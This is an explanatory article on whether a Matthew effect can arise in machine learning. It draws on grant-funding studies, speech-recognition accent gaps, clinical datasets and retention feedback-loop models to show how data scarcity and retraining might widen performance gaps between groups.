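# The Matthew effect in machine learning: how unequal data can compound when a biased model is deployed

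## What a Matthew effect is, and how one could arise in machine learning

The Matthew effect is the tendency of an early advantage to bring further advantage, so that the gap between those who have more and those who have less keeps growing. The term comes from the sociology of science, and scholars have since applied it to schooling, welfare policy and aging. Something similar could happen in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. A speech recognizer, which turns spoken words into text, may make more mistakes with people whose speech was scarce among its examples. If those people then use it less, the next version will have even fewer examples of their speech, and its accuracy for them may fall further behind its accuracy for others. This is plausible, but it depends on several separate conditions, any of which may not hold.

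### Credit among scientists

In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates in the United States. Although they were famous themselves, they repeatedly complained that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and obscure ones too little for work about as good. One physicist said of the world at large, "It tends to give the credit to already famous people." In 1968 Robert K. Merton drew on these interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* and named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given," while whoever has not loses even what he has.

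Merton concentrated on cases in which a well-known and a little-known scientist publish a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Their work is the same in both cases, or close to it, so a difference in credit must have some other source. When one physics laureate was unknown, famous people got the credit for things he had also figured out. After he became famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton added his own 1968 paper as an example, conceding that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that it should have carried her name as well as his.

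The Matthew effect applies to funding and students as well as credit. Universities with a strong record attract more research funds and more promising students, which in turn strengthen the record. Merton reported that six American universities had produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, and 69% of the doctorate holders who later became Nobel laureates. A Matthew effect would produce figures like these, but so would admitting the strongest students every year, even if the universities did nothing to help them.

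### What counts as a Matthew effect

Strictly, a Matthew effect is a process in which an existing advantage causes further advantage, so the gap grows. A gap that only persists is not a Matthew effect, and neither is one that grows because of a constant outside cause. For example, a fast runner gets further ahead of a slow one on every lap, but her lead doesn't make her any faster.

A simple rule makes the difference easier to see. Write g(t) for the gap in round t, and suppose that

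g(t+1) = a × g(t) + c

Here *a* is how many points of gap each present point leaves behind in the next round, and *c* is whatever outside causes add every time. Four choices of *a* and *c*, all starting from a gap of 12 points, give these results:

| Process | a | c | Gap over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause only | 0 | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Half inherited, half from outside | 0.5 | 6 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
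| The runner | 1 | 3 | 12, 15, 18, 21 |
| Matthew effect | 1.25 | 0 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

A steady gap of 12 points can come entirely from outside, or half of it can come from the previous gap, and the figures will look the same. The runner's lead and the Matthew effect are also hard to tell apart for the first few rounds, particularly if the measurements are noisy. Someone who has only the numbers, and doesn't know what produced them, could easily pick the wrong row.

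For much the same reason, Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, argue that sociologists should measure the process rather than the inequality it produces. They use the Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Calculating it means following two almost identical starting positions and averaging the logarithm of the factor by which the distance between them grows at each step. A positive value means small differences grow into large ones. For the rule above, the exponent is the natural logarithm of *a*, which is about 0.22 for the Matthew effect in the table and zero for the runner. Bask and Bask also reserve "cumulative advantage" for what happens to one person over time and "Matthew effect" for the distance between people. Two people can both be gaining, or both losing, while the distance between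 them grows.

Other sociologists use the words more loosely. DiPrete and Eirich, in a 2006 review on which Bask and Bask draw, found that "cumulative advantage" had acquired several meanings. In the general mechanism they describe, a favorable position becomes a resource that yields further gains relative to others. This can magnify small differences and makes it hard for anyone who is behind to catch up. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment*, a paper on jobs and well-being, lists three forms of the process: a higher rate of return on a larger starting stock, long exposure to good or bad conditions, and one status opening the way to the next, as schooling does to a job and a job to earnings. The higher rate of return is a Matthew effect in the strict sense. Long exposure to poverty may do damage at a constant rate, in which case it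 resembles the runner. A chain from schooling to earnings may widen an early difference or only pass it along.

Whether inequality has grown also depends on how it is measured. Daniel Rigney, in *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, imagines one saver with $1,000 and another with $100, both earning 10% a year. After ten years they have $2,594 and $259. The gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, but the ratio is still ten to one. Rigney calls this a relative Matthew effect, because both savers got richer and the richer one gained more. In an absolute Matthew effect, the poorer saver would lose money.

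### Evidence from research grants

Able people tend to win both early and later, so it is hard to show that one advantage causes the next. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) addresses this problem by comparing grant applicants separated mostly by luck. The Dutch national research council offers recent PhDs an early-career grant of €250,000. Its committees score the applicants and fund everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have nearly identical scores, so which side they land on is close to random. If the narrow winners later do better than the narrow losers, the grant itself is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

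After four years, the narrow winners had collected about €40,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original €250,000. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners' total was more than double the losers'. The council's mid-career grant went to 26% of the narrow winners and 10% of the narrow losers. Applicants with neighboring scores elsewhere in the ranking did not diverge like this, as one would expect if the grant rather than ability caused the gap.

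Better science does not seem to explain the gap in mid-career grants, because Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding threshold after the award. Part of the gap arose because many losers stopped applying. Only 40% of them entered the mid-career competition, compared with 59% of the winners. This difference reflects a choice not to compete, since the losers had not left academia or the country in greater numbers. The percentages imply a success rate of 25% for the losers who applied and 44% for the winners who did. The missing applications account for roughly a third to a half of the gap, depending on whether one takes the difference in application rates or in success rates first.

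Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 14 programs from six funders in Europe and North America, and found a smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those with early funding later won a further grant, against 15% of those without. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eleven. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore came from differences between them that existed before the early funding was awarded. The rest came mainly from researchers with early funding being more likely to apply again. In a statistical model of all the applicants, a typical researcher with early funding had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, against 29% for one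 without. Traag and colleagues found no robust sign that reviewers favored people who had won before.

So the Dutch result probably overstates how strong the effect is in general, but its method is sound. Dropout will also matter in machine learning, where people can stop using a system that serves them badly.

### Training a model, and training it again

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means setting those numbers using examples, called the training data. A speech recognizer is typically trained on recordings paired with correct transcripts. A loss function scores the model's answer on each example, giving worse answers a higher loss. Average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimization, looks for the parameters that give the lowest mean loss over all the examples.

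Suppose that 95% of the recordings come from speakers with a majority accent and 5% from speakers with a minority accent. The quantity that training tries to make small is then

mean loss = 0.95 × (mean loss, majority accent) + 0.05 × (mean loss, minority accent)

Cutting the majority's loss by one unit counts as much as cutting the minority's by 19. This can happen without any prejudice against the minority accent, because the weights only reflect the number of recordings of each accent. A group is data-rich if it supplies a lot of usable training data and data-poor if it supplies little.

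Group error is a model's average error on the members of one group, which developers should measure on examples not used in training. For speech, a convenient measure is the share of words the model gets wrong. If that share is 6% for the majority accent and 18% for the minority, and speakers use the system in the same proportions as above, the overall error rate is 6.6%. A company that looks only at the overall rate will think its product is decent. Rigney's point about yardsticks applies here too. If a better method later reduces the two error rates to 3% and 12%, the gap shrinks from 12 points to nine, but the minority's error rate goes from three times the majority's to four times. Anyone who claims that a gap "grew" should specify whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

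Deployment is putting a model into use. Retraining is fitting a deployed model again on data from its use. When a company retrains its speech recognizer on what customers say to it, the new version is trained on data that the old version helped bring in, which can create a feedback loop.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for a Matthew effect in machine learning needs all of the following:

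1. A group with less data gets a worse model.
2. A worse model brings in less data, or poorer data, from that group.
3. The developer retrains the model on what comes in.
4. Nothing offsets this strongly enough to stop the gap growing.

The recognizer with error rates of 6% and 18% could produce a Matthew effect as follows, using invented figures for what happens next. Because it gets 18% of their words wrong, some speakers with the minority accent give up on dictation. Others keep to short commands or imitate the majority accent, so their recordings don't reflect how they normally speak. When the company retrains the model a year later, the minority accent makes up 4% of the recordings, down from 5%. The new model gets 4% of words wrong for the majority and 17% for the minority. Both error rates have fallen, but the gap has grown from 12 percentage points to 13, so in Rigney's terms this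 would be a relative Matthew effect.

A growing accuracy gap between accents is a Matthew effect only if the earlier gap caused the growth. The gap might instead have grown because the company switched to microphones that happen to suit the majority's voices, or because the minority accent is changing quickly and old recordings no longer represent it. The example of research grants suggests a cleaner test. Researchers could randomly assign recognizers of different quality to two similar groups of minority-accent speakers and compare the recordings that come back. They could then retrain a separate model on each group's recordings and see whether the group that started with the worse recognizer also ends up with the worse successor.

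Any one of these premises can fail on its own. If the two accents are similar, the model may learn most of what it needs for one from recordings of the other, so that having little data barely reduces accuracy for the minority. If people cannot avoid the system, say because their bank uses it to answer the phone, bad service may not reduce the number of recordings at all. A company that pays speakers to read scripts, and never keeps what its customers say, has no loop of this kind, however badly its product works for some of them. An extra hour of speech may also improve accuracy far more for a group with little data than for one with a lot, which is one reason a gap can narrow.

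In the rule for gaps, the premises about data, use and retraining together imply that *a* is larger than zero. The premise that nothing offsets the loop is the stronger claim that *a* is larger than one. If *a* is 0.5, the loop exists, but a gap still halves each round once its outside causes are gone. A value above one cannot last forever. At 1.25, a gap of 12 percentage points would pass 100 after ten rounds, which is impossible for a gap between two shares of words. Merton expected gaps in science to widen only "until dampened by countervailing processes," and warned against assuming that a period of exponential growth will continue.

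This argument is easy to confuse with the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is a belief that makes itself true. For example, a rumor that a sound bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Merton saw a self-fulfilling prophecy in how people read scientific papers. They expect a famous scientist's paper to be important, so they read it more carefully and get more out of it. But a bank run doesn't involve a widening gap between groups, and the recognizer's loop could run without anyone holding a belief about the minority accent.

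Performative prediction is a much broader category that covers any case in which a deployed model changes the data it later receives. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam may lead drivers to take another road, so the jam never forms and the forecast turns out wrong. The recognizer that puts off some of its speakers is also performative because it changes the recordings the company receives. It produces a Matthew effect only if that change widens the next model's gap, and the wider gap then changes the recordings further in the same direction.

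## How less data from a group becomes more errors for it

The argument's first premise is that a model performs worse for a group with less data. The model may have too few of the group's examples to learn its patterns, or training to minimize average loss, which gives larger groups more weight, may settle on a compromise that suits a larger group better. More data fixes the shortage of examples, but it doesn't change the compromise if the groups' proportions stay the same.

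### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a speech recognizer has to learn a single cutoff, the length in milliseconds at which a vowel counts as long. The best cutoff averages 100 for speakers with the majority accent and 120 for speakers with the minority accent. Individual speakers in both groups typically differ from their group's average by about 10. The company has 400 recordings, 380 from the majority and 20 from the minority. Each recording gives one speaker's best cutoff, and the loss is the squared difference between that cutoff and the model's.

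If the model uses one cutoff for everybody, training puts it at about 101 milliseconds, because 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101. That is 1 millisecond off for the average majority speaker and 19 off for the average minority speaker. Four million recordings in the same proportions would give the same result. A model with a separate cutoff for each accent doesn't have to average the two groups, but it has only 20 recordings from which to learn the minority cutoff, and a different 20 speakers would give a noticeably different one.

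Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a general way to separate these causes. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. A group's expected error is then the sum of three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, given the information available about each person.
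- Bias is the error that comes from the distance between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of all those models. The word is a statistical term here and doesn't imply prejudice.
- Variance is the error that comes from individual models scattering around their average.

For the vowel cutoff, the parts come to:

| Model and accent | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
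| One shared cutoff, majority | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 101.25 |
| One shared cutoff, minority | 100 | 361 | 0.25 | 461.25 |
| Separate cutoffs, majority | 100 | 0 | 0.26 | 100.26 |
| Separate cutoffs, minority | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |

Ten times as many recordings would divide the variance by ten and leave the other two columns alone. Raising the minority's share to half would move the shared cutoff to 110, which lowers the minority's bias from 361 to 100 but raises the majority's from 1 to 100. Only a more flexible model removes the bias for both. Noise responds to none of this. Reducing it takes new information about each speaker, such as how fast they are talking. (The parts add up this neatly for squared losses. When the loss simply counts wrong answers, scatter can also help, because an unusual model may be right where the typical one is wrong.)

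Large neural networks are flexible enough to represent a separate rule for each group, but training doesn't always find those rules. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues on chest X-rays, in which networks could easily have told men from women. The model was still less accurate for whichever sex was in the minority than a model trained on that sex alone would have been.

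Chen and colleagues tested their decomposition on US census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed more of the high earners among women than among men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut that gap by 40%, so much of it was variance. But when they extended the fitted curves to unlimited data, a gap of about four percentage points remained. Men supplied about two thirds of the records but had the higher overall error rate. Their incomes were apparently harder to predict from the available facts. One estimate of the noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

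The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from clinical notes. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients out of five ethnic groups, although they made up 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. A group with little data can therefore have the lowest error if its outcomes are easy to predict.

### What happens when a group's share changes

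Comparing groups mixes up the amount of data with everything else that differs between them. A better test is to keep the group the same and change its data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, did this with five datasets, training models on many different mixtures of two groups. They then fitted a curve to each group's loss:

group loss ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

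Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number of examples. Only the group's own data can reduce the first term of the loss, while data from anyone can reduce the second. The exponents p and q set how quickly each term falls as data is added, and δ is the loss that no amount of data can remove.

The answer depended heavily on the task. In one, a model had to decide whether the thing in a picture moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). In another, it had to predict a book review's star rating from the text, and the groups were history and fantasy. Putting numbers into the fitted curves gives:

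| Group | Its own examples | All examples | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal pictures | 500 | 10,000 | 20% wrong |
| Animal pictures | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6.7% wrong |
| History reviews | 2,500 | 50,000 | 0.538 stars off |
| History reviews | 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.536 stars off |
| History reviews | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.69 stars off |

The model learned almost nothing about birds from pictures of planes, so its performance on animals depended on how many animal pictures it was trained on. But readers praise and criticize books in similar words across genres, so fantasy reviews were nearly as useful as history reviews for improving performance on history.

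The exact figures are not very reliable. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameters can fit the same results. In one of their experiments, they fitted curves to ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, then used the curves to choose the share of history reviews in a new set of 40,000, to try to minimize the worse-off genre's loss. The recommended shares ranged from almost zero to 82%.

Their other results are more reliable. In the picture task, even the error averaged over the whole population rose sharply once animals fell below 10% of the training set. If the curves have the same shape for both groups, the training mixture with the lowest average error contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. For a group that makes up 5% of users, with p at 0.5, the formula gives a share of about 12% of the training data. So a company that collects very little data from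 a small group may also be raising its average error across all users.

Rolf and colleagues also gave the smaller group's examples extra weight in training, which changes the compromise but adds no new examples. On the image tasks, the extra weight helped most when the group's share was tiny, but it helped less than a better mixture of real data. It had little effect on two of the other datasets and made the book-review model worse. More data did not always help either. A collection of 16,965 skin photographs included 7,401 from one study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out made the model slightly better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones in the remaining photographs.

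In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal representations to explain why a group's share of the training data matters much more in some tasks than in others. An internal representation is the list of numbers a neural network turns each input into before producing an answer. If two groups with the same diagnosis get nearly the same representations, what the network learns from one should carry over to the other. The researchers trained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Their chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its last round of training had included only older patients or none. Their skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source if it had trained on none of them.

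Across their datasets, the further apart two groups' representations were, the more a group's share of the training data affected the model's accuracy on that group. Forcing the representations closer together during training reduced this effect, suggesting that the link is causal. They also tested two large radiology models and found that balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type or angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by about three points. These experiments only replaced one group's examples with another's, and they split people into two coarse groups at a time. "Non-white," for instance, may include a smaller group whose share matters a great deal.

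### Speech recognition across accents

Accents differ in the sounds that a speech recognizer has to turn into words, so a group's own data should matter here. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched for age, gender and length, and compared the machine transcripts with human ones. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number actually spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and in all five systems it was nearly twice as high for Black speakers. The error rate passed 50%, which could make a transcript useless, in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of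 the white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to the acoustic model, the component that interprets sound. The systems' word lists covered at least 98% of what both groups said, and the gap remained when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Dialect seems to matter more than race as such. The Black speakers from Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and the systems did about as well with them as with white speakers in Sacramento. However, the Black and white speakers came from separate interview projects, so differences in recording may account for part of the gap. The researchers also didn't measure the training data, so a shortage of data is only the most likely explanation.

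Speech recognizers have since been trained on far more data, including 680,000 hours of speech for OpenAI's Whisper. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this growth had closed the gap, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error, so their figures describe the worst case. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English. It shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. Some newer systems were far worse than older ones for particular speakers. On one list of sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier Whisper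 model for native speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

This is not a Matthew effect in itself, because the 16 systems came from eight organizations and were not successive versions of one product learning from its own users. Metzger and colleagues attribute the problem to testing. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered a range of accents, so a developer could easily make a system worse for some speakers without finding out.

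*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers and counted the extra errors associated with two features of the dialect: leaving out "is" or "are," as in "she happy," and shortening final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test." Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors from these features did not consistently shrink. In terms of Rolf and colleagues' curve, more speech from everyone may have reduced the shared part of the loss without reducing the part that depends on the group's own data. That data is scarce in text, which the language component of a recognizer learns from. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open training collections.

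The most direct evidence that a lack of data leads to more errors is that adding the missing speech reduces them. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes how developers used a dialect classifier to find suitable recordings, then trained a speech recognizer further on them. The relative gap in errors between African American and mainstream English fell by 38.9%. For Jamaican Patois, Madden and colleagues collected about 43 hours of speech. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, the largest version of Whisper got 89% of Patois words wrong before any further training on Patois. A smaller version trained on the new recordings got 30% wrong. Madden and colleagues' fitted curve implies that doubling the recordings cuts the error rate by about 17%, and doubling the size of the model cuts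 it by about 16%.

But equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal results. Mojarad and Tang mention a recognizer for Irish that was trained on data balanced across dialects and still performed better on some than on others.

### Clinical genetics

In clinical genetics, people of European ancestry supply most of the data. Many of the DNA variants in a genetic risk score don't cause disease themselves but tend to be inherited along with a variant that does. How often the two are inherited together differs between populations, so a score fitted to one population may predict less well in another.

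Cancer research shows how quickly a dataset can run short of patients when it is divided into specific prediction tasks. *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* uses The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumor data in which fewer than 10% of the patients are African American. The researchers grouped patients by genetic ancestry and used gene or protein activity to predict whether each would do well or badly. Combining 40 cancer categories, two kinds of molecular data, four outcomes and five time limits gave them 1,600 possible tasks. Only 447 had at least five African American and five European American patients both among those who did well and among those who did badly, and the researchers kept only those tasks.

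Nearly three quarters of the tasks had too few patients for a reliable experiment. Even five patients is very few, since one mistake changes the error rate by 20 percentage points. A shortage of data can make a model worse for a group and also make it hard to tell how much worse.

### Fewer records and worse records

Petersen and colleagues argue that not every gap comes from a shortage of data. In the chest X-ray experiment, networks trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including collapsed lung. One likely reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image. Ultrasound likewise produces poorer images of obese patients. Missing measurements can also cause a gap. Changing hormone levels affect many diagnoses in women, so women are harder to diagnose with a model that lacks hormone measurements. These problems are all noise in Chen and colleagues'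 sense, and more records of the same kind will not reduce it.

In work on brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues found that replacing some of the men in the training set with women slightly improved accuracy for both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when two groups follow the same pattern but the pattern is clearer in one group's data, so the other group may gain more from that data than from its own.

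The labels can also be wrong. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that the labels in a standard X-ray collection were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over, and the models also performed poorly for this group. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

More data can make up for random labeling errors, but not for systematic ones. If one in five of a group's yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, any real difference between sick and healthy patients looks only 60% as large, and a model needs roughly 2.8 times as many records from that group to detect it as well as it would with correct labels (1 ÷ 0.6²). If doctors instead miss a quarter of the group's cases, a disease that affects 20% of the group will appear in only about 15% of its records, however many are collected.

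*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a test of systematic mislabeling. The researchers relabeled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained models on these labels, and checked them against the correct ones. Where the groups were hard to tell apart from the images, the false labels did no significant harm, because the model learned the right pattern from the other group. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy the mislabeled group lost. This fits what Alloula and colleagues found about a group's share of the data. When a model can distinguish a group, its accuracy for that group depends on the group's own data, so it drops more when that data is scarce or wrong.

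"Poorer data" in the second premise must therefore cover both fewer records and worse ones, such as recordings of people imitating the majority accent. Better records can also narrow a performance gap between groups. Petersen and colleagues cite a skin-disease model that worked less well on some skin colors than on others. Further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the difference.

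Systematic errors are especially hard to catch because they usually affect the test data too. If the people who transcribe the company's recordings routinely change "she happy" to "she's happy," the next recognizer will learn to add a word the speaker didn't say, and the company's tests will count that word as correct.

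## When badly served users leave

The argument's second premise is that a worse model brings in less data. The simplest way this can happen is for the people it serves badly to leave. A company that retrains its speech recognizer on customers' recordings gets no more recordings from someone who has gone back to typing.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, studied how people responded when Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of experiments in the technology industry, users first put more effort into rewording their searches, then "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently." Worse results may therefore have increased the number of searches for a while. The review also reports that a change in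 how social media rank posts takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users, so a two-week test would miss most of the effect.

Several platforms have also kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that these users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay than users who got the normal ranking.

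So people respond to the quality of a service. But these results are averages over all users, which means they don't show whether a group with a worse model leaves faster than a group with a better one, or whether the next model gets worse as a result.

### A model of staying and leaving

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what would follow if it did. In their model, time passes in rounds. In each round, users try the current model and decide whether to stay, some new users arrive, and the developer retrains the model on whoever is there. The number of users from a group g in the next round is

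N_g(t+1) = N_g(t) × r(L_g) + b_g

Here L_g is the group's error, r is retention, the share of users who stay, and b_g is the constant number of new arrivals each round. Retention falls as the group's error rises. Each user supplies one data point, so a group that loses users counts for less when the model is trained to minimize average loss. That can raise the group's error and lower its retention further.

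A fixed point is a state that the loop reproduces unchanged, for instance because each group loses 1,000 users and gains 1,000 new ones in every round. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. In practice, the number of users always fluctuates a little, so an unstable fixed point cannot last, even if it is perfectly fair.

To test for stability, one asks how a small change in the size of each group now would change the size of each group in the next round. These effects form a matrix, called the Jacobian. The fixed point is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular combinations of changes, are below one in absolute value. For K groups of equal size with equal errors, the test comes down to one number:

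a = r(L) + |r′(L)| × ρ / K

The fixed point is unstable if *a* is above one. This is the same *a* as in the rule for gaps, but with the gap measured in users. The first term appears because a group that is larger now will have more users left in the next round. The second term is the effect of retraining. It multiplies r′, the rate at which retention changes with error, by ρ, which measures how much a model can improve for one group by getting worse for another. For a model with one parameter, ρ is the sum of the squared slopes of the groups' losses, divided by the curvature of the mean loss.

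If a flexible model can minimize each group's loss separately, no small adjustment would help either group, so both slopes are zero and ρ is zero too. Then *a* equals the retention, which is below one, and the loop cannot amplify anything. This conclusion assumes that every group has enough examples to determine its losses exactly, as Hashimoto and colleagues do in their stability analysis. Their result therefore covers the compromise between groups but not the errors that come from having too few examples.

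### Two groups and one number

Their simplest example resembles the shared vowel cutoff. The ideal prediction is −1 for everyone in one group and +1 for everyone in the other, but the model has to predict a single number for all of them. The loss is the squared error, and the fraction of users who stay each round is exp(−loss). If the groups are the same size, the model learns to predict zero, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% of users stay. With 1,000 arrivals per group each round, each group has 1,582 users at this fixed point, including 582 who stayed from the previous round.

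Now suppose that by chance there are 1,700 users at −1 and 1,500 at +1. Training moves the prediction to (−1,700 + 1,500) ÷ 3,200, or −0.0625, which is slightly closer to the larger group:

| | Group at −1 | Group at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users now | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Loss | 0.879 | 1.129 |
| Retention | 41.5% | 32.3% |
| Users who stay | 706 | 485 |
| New arrivals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users next round | 1,706 | 1,485 |

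The difference grows by about 10%, from 200 users to 221. The gap in loss grows at nearly the same rate, from 0.25 to 0.28. This is a Matthew effect in the strict sense because nothing outside the loop favors either group.

The 10% comes from a general formula. Put the groups at −m and +m instead, let N be the size of each at the fixed point, and let d be a small difference in users between them:

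1. Training moves the prediction toward the larger group by m × d/2N.
2. The larger group's loss falls from m² to about m² − m²d/N, and the smaller group's rises by the same amount.
3. Retention starts at exp(−m²) for both. It is now higher for the larger group, and lower for the smaller one, by about exp(−m²) × m²d/N.
4. Each group has about N users, so the larger one keeps an extra exp(−m²) × m²d of them and the smaller one loses that many. This widens the difference by 2m² × exp(−m²) × d.
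5. The original difference also carries over at the ordinary retention rate, which contributes exp(−m²) × d.
6. Both groups get the same number of new arrivals, so these cancel out.

Adding the two contributions gives a growth factor of

a = exp(−m²) × (1 + 2m²)

| m | Retention when the groups are equal | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.10 |
| 1.12 | 29% | 1.00 |
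| 1.5 | 11% | 0.58 |

The formula in terms of ρ gives the same answer. At m = 1, the slopes of the two losses are 2 and −2, and the curvature is 2. So ρ is (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4, and *a* is 0.368 + 0.368 × 4/2 = 1.10.

Beyond m = 0.7, the growth factor falls as the groups get further apart. At m = 1.5, the compromise is so bad for everyone that only 11% of users stay. Each group then has 1,118 users, 1,000 of whom have just arrived. Retraining still favors the larger group, but too few users stay for this to matter much, and the equal numbers of new arrivals make the group sizes more equal. A difference of 100 users shrinks to about 58 in the next round.

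The groups converge only when the difference in their sizes is fairly small. At m = 1.5, groups of 2,000 and 1,000 become 1,736 and 1,018. But groups of 10,000 and 1,000 become 10,283 and 1,001, because the prediction is so close to the larger group that most of that group's users stay, and its lead keeps growing. Two services with the same model and the same arrivals could therefore end up with different mixes of users because one started with a more lopsided set.

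Once one group dominates at m = 1, its loss approaches zero, so hardly any of its users leave and it grows by nearly 1,000 users a round forever. The smaller group never disappears, because 1,000 newcomers still arrive each round, but about 98% of them leave after trying the service. No real model has zero loss for anyone, though. If users are scattered around −1 and +1 enough to add 0.1 to everyone's loss, the growth factor near equality falls from 1.10 to slightly below one, and small differences between the groups shrink instead of growing. So whether the loop amplifies a small gap can depend on details that a developer is unlikely to know precisely.

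Hashimoto and colleagues give two more examples. In the first, the loss is the absolute error rather than its square, so the best single prediction is the median, which falls exactly on the larger group even if it has only one more person. No retention function can make equality stable in this case. In the second, a model learns to sort points from two groups into two classes. The groups start out the same size and the model is accurate for both, but random fluctuations then tip it toward one of them. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from the other group. In most runs, though, accuracy dropped sharply only after about 300 rounds, which would take 300 years if a developer retrained the model once a year.

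### Where new users come from

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, extended this model to a broader class of systems. They proved that once a group's share of users starts to change, it keeps moving in the same direction. The proof assumes that a larger share for one group makes the model better for that group and worse for the other, that users are more likely to stay when the model works better for their group, and that the service starts with almost no users.

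They also worked out where the shares end up. A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive, which happens when its size is b ÷ (1 − r). The long-run ratio between two groups is therefore

N₁/N₂ = (b₁/b₂) × (1 − r₂)/(1 − r₁)

If two groups gain new users at the same rate, but the better-served group retains 90% of its users each period and the other retains 80%, the better-served group ends up twice as large. If its retention rises to 95%, it ends up four times as large. When retention is high, a few percentage points make a large difference to a group's eventual size.

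But a minority's share of users can fall without a Matthew effect. If the developer never retrained the model, retention of 90% and 80% would still produce a ratio of two to one, and the shares would then stop moving. The gap reinforces itself only in the further shift, when retraining on the new mixture raises retention from 90% to 95%. Someone who sees a minority's share fall cannot tell whether a Matthew effect is involved without knowing whether the model also got worse for the minority.

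The reason people leave also matters. Errors drive people away from a speech recognizer, but a loan applicant may give up after a rejection even if it was accurate. A fairness constraint applied each round can therefore equalize something other than what makes people leave. Zhang and colleagues expect a mixture of causes in practice, but they had no measurements of them. They tested their results on census records, to which they had to add simulated departures.

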